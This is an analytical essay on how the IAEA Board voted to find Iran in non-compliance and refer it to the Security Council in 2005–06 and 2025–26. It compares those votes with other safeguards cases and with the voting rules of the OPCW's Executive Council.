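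The whole increase from 22 to 27 therefore came from five states that sat on both Boards and switched from abstaining to voting in favor: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. The agreement with Russia and China may have made it easier for the other three to follow, though the roll calls do not show whether it did.

The Movement's ministers still publicly supported Iran afterwards. At a meeting in Malaysia in May 2006, they reaffirmed every state's right to peaceful nuclear technology and warned against attacks on nuclear plants, according to Dawn's *NAM supports Iran, condemns Israel* (2006). Less than four months after voting to report Iran, eight governments could support a general statement of the rights it was claiming. Joint statements are therefore a poor guide to how the Movement's members will vote.

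### Objections to the way the Board acted

The Board had passed seven resolutions on Iran between September 2003 and August 2005, all by consensus. Opponents of the September 2005 resolution objected to abandoning that practice. Minty said in February 2006 that consensus had been "well within our grasp" and that members disagreed only about the paragraph asking for a report to the Council. He thought they could all have accepted the resolution if the Board had postponed the report until March.

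The sponsors had the right to call a vote, and waiting for everyone to agree would have let a single member friendly to Iran block action. But the six powers had already agreed that the Council would do nothing before March, so the postponement Minty wanted would hardly have delayed the Council. An immediate report was useful to the sponsors mainly as a signal to Iran.

Governments' views of consensus depended on what they wanted from it. The United States had benefited from the search for consensus when developing countries asked for more Board seats. But it accepted a majority vote on Iran, while South Africa defended consensus.

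ElBaradei described Iran's breaches in November 2003, but the Board waited more than 22 months to call them non-compliance and another four to report them to the Security Council. By then Iran had corrected many of them. The restart at Isfahan led to the finding, although it broke a promise to the Europeans and not the safeguards agreement.

Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) says that the Board had held back in September and November so that Iran could "choose diplomacy over confrontation". This explanation is reasonable, and the delay gave Iran time, but it also means that governments used a legal finding as a bargaining tool. If the breaches of 2003 were non-compliance, they were already so when ElBaradei first reported them, and Article XII.C does not require the Board to wait for negotiations to fail. South Africa's Minty objected for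 a different reason, arguing that the Board should not report Iran before the Agency had reached a definitive assessment.

Long before the votes, the Non-Aligned Movement had raised the issue of asking Iran to suspend lawful work. Iran Watch's *Statement by the Non-Aligned Movement at IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2003) objects that the Board was asking Iran to do more than the treaty or the Additional Protocol required. In 2005 the Board called the suspension voluntary and "non legally binding", but also "essential". It also asked Iran to reconsider building a heavy-water reactor, ratify the Protocol, and give inspectors access to individuals, purchasing records and some military workshops. The Board acknowledged in its resolution that this access went beyond Iran's formal obligations.

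The sponsors answered that Iran had created a "confidence deficit" by hiding its work, and that ordinary inspections could not make up for it. ElBaradei agreed that inspectors needed extra access, which he called a prerequisite for reconstructing the programme's history. This is a good argument for letting inspectors interview people and read documents, because those measures could show whether Iran had declared everything. It is weaker as an argument for suspending enrichment, because stopping declared centrifuges does not help inspectors find undeclared ones, although it does slow a country that might later use the declared ones for a weapon.

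South Africa and the Movement were right about the law. The Board could ask Iran to suspend enrichment but had no power to order it to. An American official told Kerr that the United States intended to seek a Security Council resolution making the Board's requests legally binding.

### Pressure on India

Iranian diplomats had expected India's support and were surprised when it voted against Iran in September. The nuclear deal that Bush and Singh had announced two months earlier still needed a change in American law, and critics concluded that India had voted this way to save the deal.

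Some American pressure on India is on record. Lewis wrote just after the vote that Washington had put great pressure on India, and Kerr reported that American officials were still lobbying India in October to support a later referral. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, said publicly that the nuclear deal would die in Congress if India did not support the United States over Iran at the next vote. The State Department called this his personal opinion. Hiro claims in Outlook India that the White House threatened before the September vote not to recommend the deal to Congress, but he gives no source.

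India gave a different reason for its vote. On the day it voted for the resolution, it disputed the finding of non-compliance and said it supported the resolution because the text kept the matter at the IAEA. This explains why India could accept the weaker draft, but not why it voted yes instead of abstaining like Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka. In February 2006, India voted to report Iran to the Security Council, a step it had earlier been glad to avoid.

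The evidence shows that Americans linked India's vote on Iran to the US-India nuclear deal, and did so openly by January 2006. It is plausible that this changed India's vote. But India also had its own reasons not to want another nuclear-armed country nearby, so it might have voted the same way without the deal.

Iran applied pressure too, as the United States had. Iranian officials suggested cutting trade with countries that supported the September resolution, and a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the Board referred it to the Security Council. Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote, but India was a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, and its siding with the sponsors made it harder for Iran to describe the dispute as one between rich and developing countries.

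### The count without the designated members

IAEA's *Election of members to the Board of Governors* (2004) lists the thirteen designated members for the September 2005 vote: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2005) shows that Belgium had replaced the Netherlands by February 2006. The rest of the Board held elected seats.

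One error in the General Conference's records affects the February count. IAEA's *Resolutions and Other Decisions of the General Conference* (2006) lists Viet Nam on the 2005–06 Board and omits Venezuela. However, IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2004) shows that the Conference had elected Venezuela until 2006, and IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* lists Viet Nam among the departing members.

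The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Members counted | September 2005 | February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Board (35) | 22–1–12 | 27–3–5 |
| Designated members (13) | 9–0–4 | 12–0–1 |
| Elected members (22) | 13–1–8 | 15–3–4 |
| Elected members outside Europe (15) | 6–1–8 | 9–3–3 |

The elected members alone would have passed both resolutions, so neither result depended on the votes of the thirteen technologically advanced states. Even if every elected member that abstained had voted against, the elected members would have passed the resolutions by 13 to 9 and 15 to 7.

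Support was narrower among elected members outside Europe. In September, six of them voted to find Iran in non-compliance, one voted against and eight abstained. The resolution would have passed on their votes alone, but it would have failed by 9 votes to 6 if the abstainers had opposed it. In February, nine of the 15 voted to report Iran to the Security Council, which is a majority even if abstentions are counted as votes against.

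Rice (2006) said in *IAEA Board Resolution on Iran* that the February majority represented "all regions of the world". It did include at least one state from each of the Statute's eight areas, but Africa was divided. Egypt and Ghana voted in favour, while Algeria, Libya and South Africa abstained.

### Influence that the count leaves out

Removing the designated members' votes does not remove their other influence. Britain, France and Germany wrote the drafts, with American support. The six governments that agreed on the February referral all had designated seats, and five of them also had vetoes in the Security Council. Elected members could vote on the resulting text but had no part in the agreement. When South Africa asked to postpone the referral until March, it was trying to reopen a bargain that the six had already made. That is probably why consensus was so hard to reach on a difference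 of only one month.

Elected members could still change the drafts when the sponsors wanted their support. In September, the sponsors dropped immediate referral from the draft after Board members resisted it. In February, Egypt obtained a line that linked a solution in Iran to the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an indirect reference to Israel. Egypt then voted in favour.

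The count also does not distinguish votes cast freely from votes cast under pressure. An elected member might support a resolution because it agreed with the evidence, wanted good relations with Washington, or saw that the resolution would pass anyway. A roll call does not show which of these reasons mattered. The pressure on India is better documented than most, but its effect on India's vote is still uncertain.

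The designated seats also explain only part of this influence. The United States could have lobbied India, and Russia could have threatened a veto in the Security Council, under any system of choosing the Board. Designation guaranteed them a seat on the Board throughout the Iran dispute. Nigeria, Pakistan and Tunisia were on the Board when it found Iran in non-compliance but had left by the time it decided what to do about it. Designated members did not always side with the sponsors. In September four of the thirteen abstained, and opposition from Russia and China helped keep the case from going to the Security Council for another four months.

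### The first measures of the Security Council

Iran reacted to the February vote by carrying out its threat to stop acting as if its Additional Protocol were in force. At Iran's request, the Agency removed cameras and seals that the basic safeguards agreement did not require. Iran had already ended the suspension before the vote, and on 11 February it fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge, then four days later into a linked group of ten. Minty had warned the Board to consider how a referral would affect Iran's voluntary measures. The loss of access made it harder for inspectors to answer the questions that had led to the referral.

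The Board discussed a further report from ElBaradei in early March and sent it to the Council. American officials had planned to seek a statement first, then a binding resolution, and then sanctions by the middle or end of the summer. The Council followed that order, but more slowly.

On 29 March 2006 the Security Council's president issued a statement, agreed by all fifteen members, that called on Iran to take the steps the Board had requested. The Council asked ElBaradei to report in 30 days. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. In June the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran economic and nuclear cooperation if it suspended enrichment and returned to talks.

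On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) by 31 August. Iran's safeguards agreement still allowed enrichment under inspection, but the Council had now made the suspension legally binding.

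Iran continued enriching, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, its first sanctions over the nuclear programme. The resolution banned sales of equipment and technology that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The Council also froze the assets of 12 people and 10 organisations. Russia had resisted broader measures, and the final text contained no travel ban and exempted the power reactor Russia was building at Bushehr. The Council limited the Agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, apart from some work on light-water reactors.

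## Whether the Board has treated like cases alike

Iran's defenders often point out that other countries hid nuclear work from the IAEA and never faced sanctions. Since 1991 the Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It also discussed undeclared work in South Korea and Egypt but found neither in non-compliance. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

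| Case | Undeclared activity and scale | Cooperation | Board's decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Large programme to enrich uranium for weapons | Hid equipment from inspectors even after the Gulf War | Non-compliance | The Security Council, which had already ordered Iraq to disarm, condemned the breach |
| Romania, 1992 | Less than a gram of plutonium, separated in 1985 | A new government invited inspectors in | Non-compliance | Report to the Council for information only |
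| North Korea, 1993 | More plutonium than it had declared, amount unknown | Refused a special inspection and announced it would leave the treaty | Non-compliance, 28–2–4 | The Council asked it to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions until its 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya, 2004 | Centrifuges and a weapon design bought from a smuggling network | Gave up the programme voluntarily | Non-compliance, by consensus | Report for information only; the Council welcomed Libya's decision |
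| South Korea, 2004 | About 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, 0.7 grams of plutonium and 150 kg of uranium metal | Disclosed the enrichment itself, after refusing earlier visits | "Serious concern", no finding, no vote | None |
| Egypt, 2005 | Small irradiation experiments and unreported uranium | Corrected its reports after inspectors raised questions | "Concern", no finding, no vote | None |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Centrifuge, laser and plutonium work over many years | Corrected many reports but left questions open | Non-compliance, 22–1–12; referral, 27–3–5 | Council sanctions from December 2006 |
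| Syria, 2011 | A reactor, probably almost finished when Israel bombed it in 2007 | Cleared the site, allowed one visit, then refused more | Non-compliance and referral, 17–6–11 | No Council action |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Uranium traces from old work at undeclared sites | Gave explanations the Agency did not find credible, then restricted inspections | Non-compliance, 19–3–11; referral, 23–3–8 | Deadlock in the Council |

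The Board found Romania and Libya in non-compliance even though both cooperated. Because they had cooperated, the Board reported them to the Security Council without asking it to act. The Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea or Egypt.

### South Korea against Iran

In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol entered into force, South Korea told the Agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 1.2 per cent in Iran's undeclared centrifuge tests. Inspectors also learned that South Korean scientists had experimented with chemical enrichment around 1980 and separated plutonium in 1982. South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement required it to report all this work.

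The Board discussed the case on 26 November 2004 and adopted no resolution. In a summary, its chair said that members shared ElBaradei's serious concern. The chair added that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated.

Ten months later, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Board's membership had not changed, so the same 35 states handled the cases of South Korea, Egypt and Iran. South Korea was itself a member and voted for the finding against Iran.

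The best argument for treating the two differently is that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz, which it had prepared for with hidden research. South Korea had no such plant. Iran had also changed its account several times, and inspectors still had important questions after two and a half years, while South Korea answered most of theirs within three months.

The small quantities are a weaker argument. South Korea's plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms the Agency treats as enough for one bomb, but the amounts Iran had enriched or separated by 2003 were also far too small for a weapon. South Korea's disclosure was not especially quick either. It came more than twenty years after the plutonium experiment, and the government had turned down requests to visit its laser laboratories in 2002 and 2003. By August 2004 its new Protocol gave inspectors wider access,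 so they might have discovered the work anyway.

Article XII.C of the Statute refers to "any non-compliance", with no minimum quantity and no exception for a state that confesses. INFCIRC/153 requires the Board to give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it when the Agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. Defenders of the Board can cite this passage, but it does not provide that a known breach stops being a breach once the state has explained it.

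The inconsistency is clearest when Romania is compared with South Korea. Romania's plutonium experiment was about as small as South Korea's, and its new government volunteered the information about what the previous regime had done. The Board still found Romania in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. It could have done the same with South Korea. Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department during the South Korean and Egyptian cases, later argued that the Board should have done so in both.

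Politics may explain the difference. South Korea was an American ally and was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons, where a formal finding would have embarrassed it. Romania's new leaders had no reason to protect the reputation of a dictatorship they had overthrown. But the Board was also lenient with Egypt, so leniency was not limited to rich countries or Western allies in Asia. Egypt was a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and few of the Movement's governments wanted the Board to pursue it.

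### Goldschmidt's standard responses

Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to settle the consequences of non-compliance before the next case arose. In papers published after he left the Agency, he proposed a general, binding resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It would work in three stages:

1. After a non-compliance finding, the state would have to give inspectors wider access than the Additional Protocol provides, including to people and documents, until the Agency was satisfied that its declarations were complete.
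2. If the state did not cooperate within a set period, it would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and other countries would stop supplying it with arms.
3. If the state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards would continue on the material and equipment it had acquired as a party.

Governments would agree to these rules without knowing whether they would next apply to a friend or a rival. The Board could also no longer ask one state for extra access but not another. In 2003–05 Iran could say that many of the Board's requests went beyond Iran's legal duties. Under Goldschmidt's scheme, Iran would have had a duty to give wider access from the moment of the finding.

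The scheme would not make the Board more consistent in finding non-compliance. It might make the Board less consistent, since members would have more reason to avoid the word "non-compliance" if it triggered a series of penalties against an ally. A written test for non-compliance, or a rule that the Director General's staff must say whether a breach has occurred, would address the inconsistency more directly. The Security Council has not adopted the scheme, which would require its five permanent members to give up some of the bargaining power they now have in each case.

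### From the finding of June 2025 to the referral

The latest Iranian case began with old uranium traces. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the Agency began investigating in 2018, initially at three undeclared locations. By June 2024 Iran still had not explained what happened at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin. The suspicious activity took place before 2003.

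Support for resolutions on Iran fell from 26 votes in November 2022 to 20 in June 2024, when 12 members abstained and only Russia and China voted against. In November 2024 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to ask the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report, which he delivered in May 2025.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. According to the IAEA's resolution of June 2026, the finding concerned Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The Board based the finding on Article XII.C but did not report Iran to the Security Council at that time.

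Legally, the finding against Iran rested on failures of disclosure, as a finding against South Korea would have done. The main difference was that Iran had gone six years without giving the Agency a credible explanation. The finding did not rest on the uranium that most alarmed Western governments, about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the level for weapons. Iran had declared this material and inspectors had verified it, and a comprehensive agreement does not limit how far a state may enrich.

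Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Grossi later said the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

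At first the suspension was partial. Grossi said in the IAEA's statement of 19 November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the strikes had not damaged. The next day the Board demanded information about the enriched uranium and the bombed sites. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports a vote of 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Iran responded by ending an inspection arrangement it had made with Grossi in Cairo two months earlier.

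War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with new attacks on nuclear sites. In June the Board again called for access but did not make a referral, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). Davenport and Rostampour (2026) write in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that on 1 September Grossi reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency".

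The Board voted for the referral on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and one member not voting. Russia, China and Niger were again opposed. The referral received four more votes than the resolution of November 2025, and four fewer members abstained. The Board had the same members both times, so the extra votes must have come from states that had not supported the earlier resolution.

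The thirteen designated members did not determine this result. Russia and China, both designated members, voted against, so at most eleven of the 23 votes in favour came from designated members. At least twelve came from elected members, who hold 22 seats, so a majority of them voted in favour.

### The legal objections and the sponsors' answers

Iran denies breaking its obligations. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the American and Israeli attacks caused what others called non-compliance, Xinhua reports. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which the Board made before they began. His explanation is more relevant to Iran's conduct since then, which the Board also criticised in September 2026.

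For that later period, Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible. Its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to Davenport and Rostampour. European Union governments replied in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, added that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

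Damage and danger can justify delays in inspecting a bombed enrichment plant, but they are a poor reason for not telling the Agency where the enriched uranium is or for keeping inspectors out of intact facilities. Iran has allowed inspections at its Bushehr power reactor, which suggests that they are possible where it wants them. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which makes access something for Iran to trade as well as a question of safety.

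The comparison with Ukraine is weaker than it looks. Ukraine has wanted inspectors at its power plants partly because they may discourage attacks, whereas Iran fears that information from inspectors could help its attackers choose targets. Mint notes that Israel attacked Iran a day after the Board's finding in 2025, and that the 2026 war began a day after the Agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing does not show that the Agency caused either attack or that the attackers used its information. But just before the referral, President Donald Trump said the United States might strike another site "very soon", so Iran had reason to worry about what inspectors would reveal.

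Russia, China and Iran also said jointly that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia argued in the Security Council that the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The resolution had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its enrichment and the Council lifted sanctions.

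This argument matters for the old sanctions but not for the referral. Article XII.C requires the Board to report non-compliance whether or not the Council already has the country on its agenda. Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"* reports a separate complaint by Iran that the Board's findings were "ultra vires", or beyond its powers. But the Statute expressly gives the Board the power to decide whether non-compliance has occurred.

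The sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had their own difficulty. Their joint statement, published by the UK government (2026), called the referral mandatory but said the Board had postponed it for more than a year. A second UK government text says the Board "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" in June 2025 and again that September to give Iran time to cooperate.

This was a sensible diplomatic reason, but the Statute does not mention a power to defer. If reporting was compulsory, the Board failed to do it for almost fifteen months. If the Board could wait, it had the discretion that South Africa claimed for it in 2006, and the sponsors needed to explain why September 2026 was the right time. They could have answered that Iran's refusal had lasted long enough, but they avoided defending that judgement by calling the step mandatory.

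### The response of the Security Council and the November Board

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany had already used the "snapback" provision of the 2015 deal, which let them restore the old UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. Western governments say those sanctions are in force, while Russia and China say the procedure was invalid. So when the referral reached the Security Council, its members already disagreed about whether Iran was under UN sanctions.

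The day after the Board's vote, they met to discuss the committee that oversees the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not let anyone reimpose sanctions on Tehran "under any circumstances". The committee has no chair and has not met since its revival in 2025.

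On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The draft received 11 votes in favour, with two abstentions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) adds that the two countries had earlier rejected eight candidates for the panel. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said the sanctions remained fully in force despite the veto.

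The Council approved the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and Grossi then briefed it on 27 October. He asked Iran for immediate access to its nuclear facilities. Iran's ambassador accused the Council of double standards for not responding to the American and Israeli strikes, according to Vesti's *МААЕ поиска незабавен достъп до ядрените съоръжения на Иран* (2026). On the day the Board voted to refer Iran to the Council, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

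When the Board met again in November, Grossi repeated that without information and access the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The four Western sponsors again called for inspections of the bombed sites. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from ABNA, an Iranian news agency strongly hostile to Grossi, describes an exchange of statements and mentions no new resolution.

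Iran, Russia and China set out terms for the full return of inspectors, which Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* lists as an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither would recur. No inspected state has such guarantees in its safeguards agreement. Iran could use these terms to refuse inspections for years, since it can always doubt an assurance, but the American government makes refusal easier each time it threatens another strike.

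### Attacks on inspected sites

The United States, a weapon state, and Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked facilities that Iran had placed under safeguards. The treaty contains no pledge against attacking safeguarded sites. In 1995 the five weapon states assured non-weapon parties, with exceptions, that they would not use nuclear weapons against them, but those assurances did not cover conventional bombs.

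Other rules do cover attacks on nuclear facilities. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In 1985 and 1990 the IAEA's General Conference declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility would violate the Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence for their strikes on Iran in June 2025. Days after the first strikes, Grossi said the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, which weakens the claim that Iran was about to attack. Davenport and Rostampour simply call the strikes illegal.

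Governments responded very differently in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's safeguarded Osirak reactor. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The General Conference then suspended technical assistance to Israel. One of the countries that attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 had a veto in the Council. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that recent vetoes have also blocked resolutions to end the war that began in February.

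The Board has no procedure comparable to a non-compliance finding for a member that bombs another country's safeguarded plant. Such an attack does not breach the attacker's own safeguards agreement, so Article XII.C does not cover it. Suspending the attacker's membership rights would need the Board's own recommendation. The United States kept its designated seat and co-sponsored the resolution reporting Iran. The Iranian mission complained that the Board could not address the causes of the crisis while it "embraces the aggressor as a member". This is overstated, since the Board could still criticise a member, but a vote against the United States would have had little practical effect.

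This inequality goes beyond different inspection duties. Iran told the Agency where its declared plants were and how it had built them, but this did not protect it from attack in June 2025. Israel's reactor at Dimona has remained outside inspection, and the Council enforces no demand concerning it. Dozens of inspected countries have never been attacked for their nuclear work, and Iran's conflict with Israel has many other causes, so the attack does not show that inspections expose countries to bombing. But a government that already fears attack now has less reason to be open with inspectors.

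The strikes also made it harder for inspectors to account for Iran's nuclear material, which is the purpose of safeguards. Before the strikes, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. By November 2026, they had been unable to verify the 440 kilograms for about a year and a half. Iran is responsible for withholding information, but the strikes created the conditions in which it did so.

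### Differences that the facts explain

Iran's refusal to resolve the Agency's questions justifies treating it more severely than South Korea or Egypt. But the Board was inconsistent in not finding those two in non-compliance, since it made that finding against Romania for a similar breach and against Libya even though Libya cooperated. The Board could remove this inconsistency by finding non-compliance for every serious failure to report and letting cooperation determine the response. Under that rule, Iran would still have been found in breach, but it would have had one less good argument that the Board applies double standards.

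The facts of a case matter much less once the Board has referred it to the Security Council. Syria had secretly built a reactor, a more serious breach than many of Iran's reporting failures, but the Council did nothing because Russia and China opposed action. North Korea refused inspections in 1993 and avoided sanctions for thirteen years, partly because China resisted them. The Council acted against Iran in 2006, when its permanent members could agree, but failed to act in 2026, when they could not. A more consistent Board would make the accusations fairer, but it could not make the penalties fairer because the Council decides them.

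## How other treaty bodies divide votes and duties

Governments have written quite different rules for other treaty bodies, including those that deal with chemical weapons, ozone-depleting gases and environmental grants. Of these three, only the chemical weapons body inspects weapons. The other two distribute money, so a country that loses a vote in them risks much less than one that the IAEA Board finds in non-compliance.

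### One ban for every party

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's (NPT) nuclear-weapon states. Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Parties that already had chemical weapons were required to declare them, destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and normally pay for the inspections. The heaviest burden therefore fell on Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, the reverse of what happens under the NPT.

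The Chemical Weapons Convention also subjects civilian chemical plants to inspection. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, explains that a country must declare plants that handle more than a set amount of particular chemicals, and inspectors then visit them. The same thresholds apply to American and Indian plants.

In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, according to Swissinfo's *Diplomática suiza Sabrina Dallafior sustituirá al español Fernando Arias*. The Chemical Weapons Convention had allowed ten years for this, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. When it was clear that both would miss the final deadline, the members voted to let them continue, with only Iran against. Neither was penalized for the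 delay, but both destroyed their declared stockpiles, and inspectors checked the work throughout.

The uniform duties have exceptions in practice. A 1998 United States law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The destruction figure also covers only what governments declared. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013 but hid other weapons. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of these munitions in May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, and Syria began destroying them in August, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

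An equal ban was also easier to agree on for chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and their armed forces valued these weapons less than nuclear ones. The Convention is therefore good evidence that possessors will accept inspected disarmament once they have decided to disarm, but weak evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states would have accepted it in 1968.

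### A council with places for large industries

The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* divides the seats by region and reserves 16 of them, "as a rule", for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

| Region | Seats | Of these, for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
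| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | – |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

This resembles the IAEA's designated seats, but the outgoing Council has no part in the choice. The states of each region pick their candidates, using published data on industry and other regional factors, and the Conference of all members elects them for two years. Members can stand for re-election immediately, and states with large industries have usually stayed on, though they still need their neighbours' support and other members' votes.

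The Conference also has more authority than its IAEA counterpart. It adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation and can instruct the Council. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, 28 votes, to decide any matter of substance. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and any 14 members can block a decision.

The voting rule is reversed for "challenge inspections", which a member can demand at short notice for a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, 31 members, vote to stop it, so friends of an accused state would find it very hard to block one. But no member asked for such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because governments feared being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or being challenged in return.

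### Russia's lost seat

Russia sat on the OPCW Executive Council from the beginning until its term ended in 2024. In November 2023 it ran against Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine for three Eastern European seats and came last (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, 2023). It received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). Russia has lost every election since, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026. A designated seat like the one it still holds on the IAEA Board would almost certainly have kept it on the Council.

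Russia could use the text of the Convention to claim a seat. Article VIII sets aside one of Eastern Europe's five seats for the state with the largest chemical industry in the region, which is very probably Russia. But the words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and the arrangement works smoothly only if a region agrees on as many candidates as it has seats. If it puts forward more, the whole Conference chooses among them.

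TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* quotes a Russian diplomat, Azar Dzhioev, who warned that any member could now demand a vote against a regional nominee it disliked. His warning is fair, because a regional quota is less useful to a region if outsiders decide who fills it, and an African or Asian government could one day lose its place in the same way. But an election also lets members respond to a state's behaviour, which the IAEA's members can hardly do.

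Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained separately that a group of allied states would hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. That share is enough to block any decision of substance. On the 2024–25 membership list in OPCW's *Executive Council*, 13 of the 41 states belonged to NATO, one short of the 14 needed to block. Even with 14 seats, they would need 14 more votes from other countries to pass a decision.

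### Majorities that cannot make members pay

The OPCW's members have outvoted large powers on important questions. In 2019 the Conference voted 106 to 19, over Russian and Chinese opposition, for a budget that funded a team to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights, according to Estado de Minas' *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia* (2021). FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from an American advocacy think tank, argues that the organisation's rules let strong majorities overcome obstruction. It also criticises members for still having imposed no consequences on Russia for using chemical weapons.

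A majority can adopt a budget but can't make every member pay its share. On 23 November 2026, OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. She asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December. Most of the gap comes from the United States, which by October had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution, American weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

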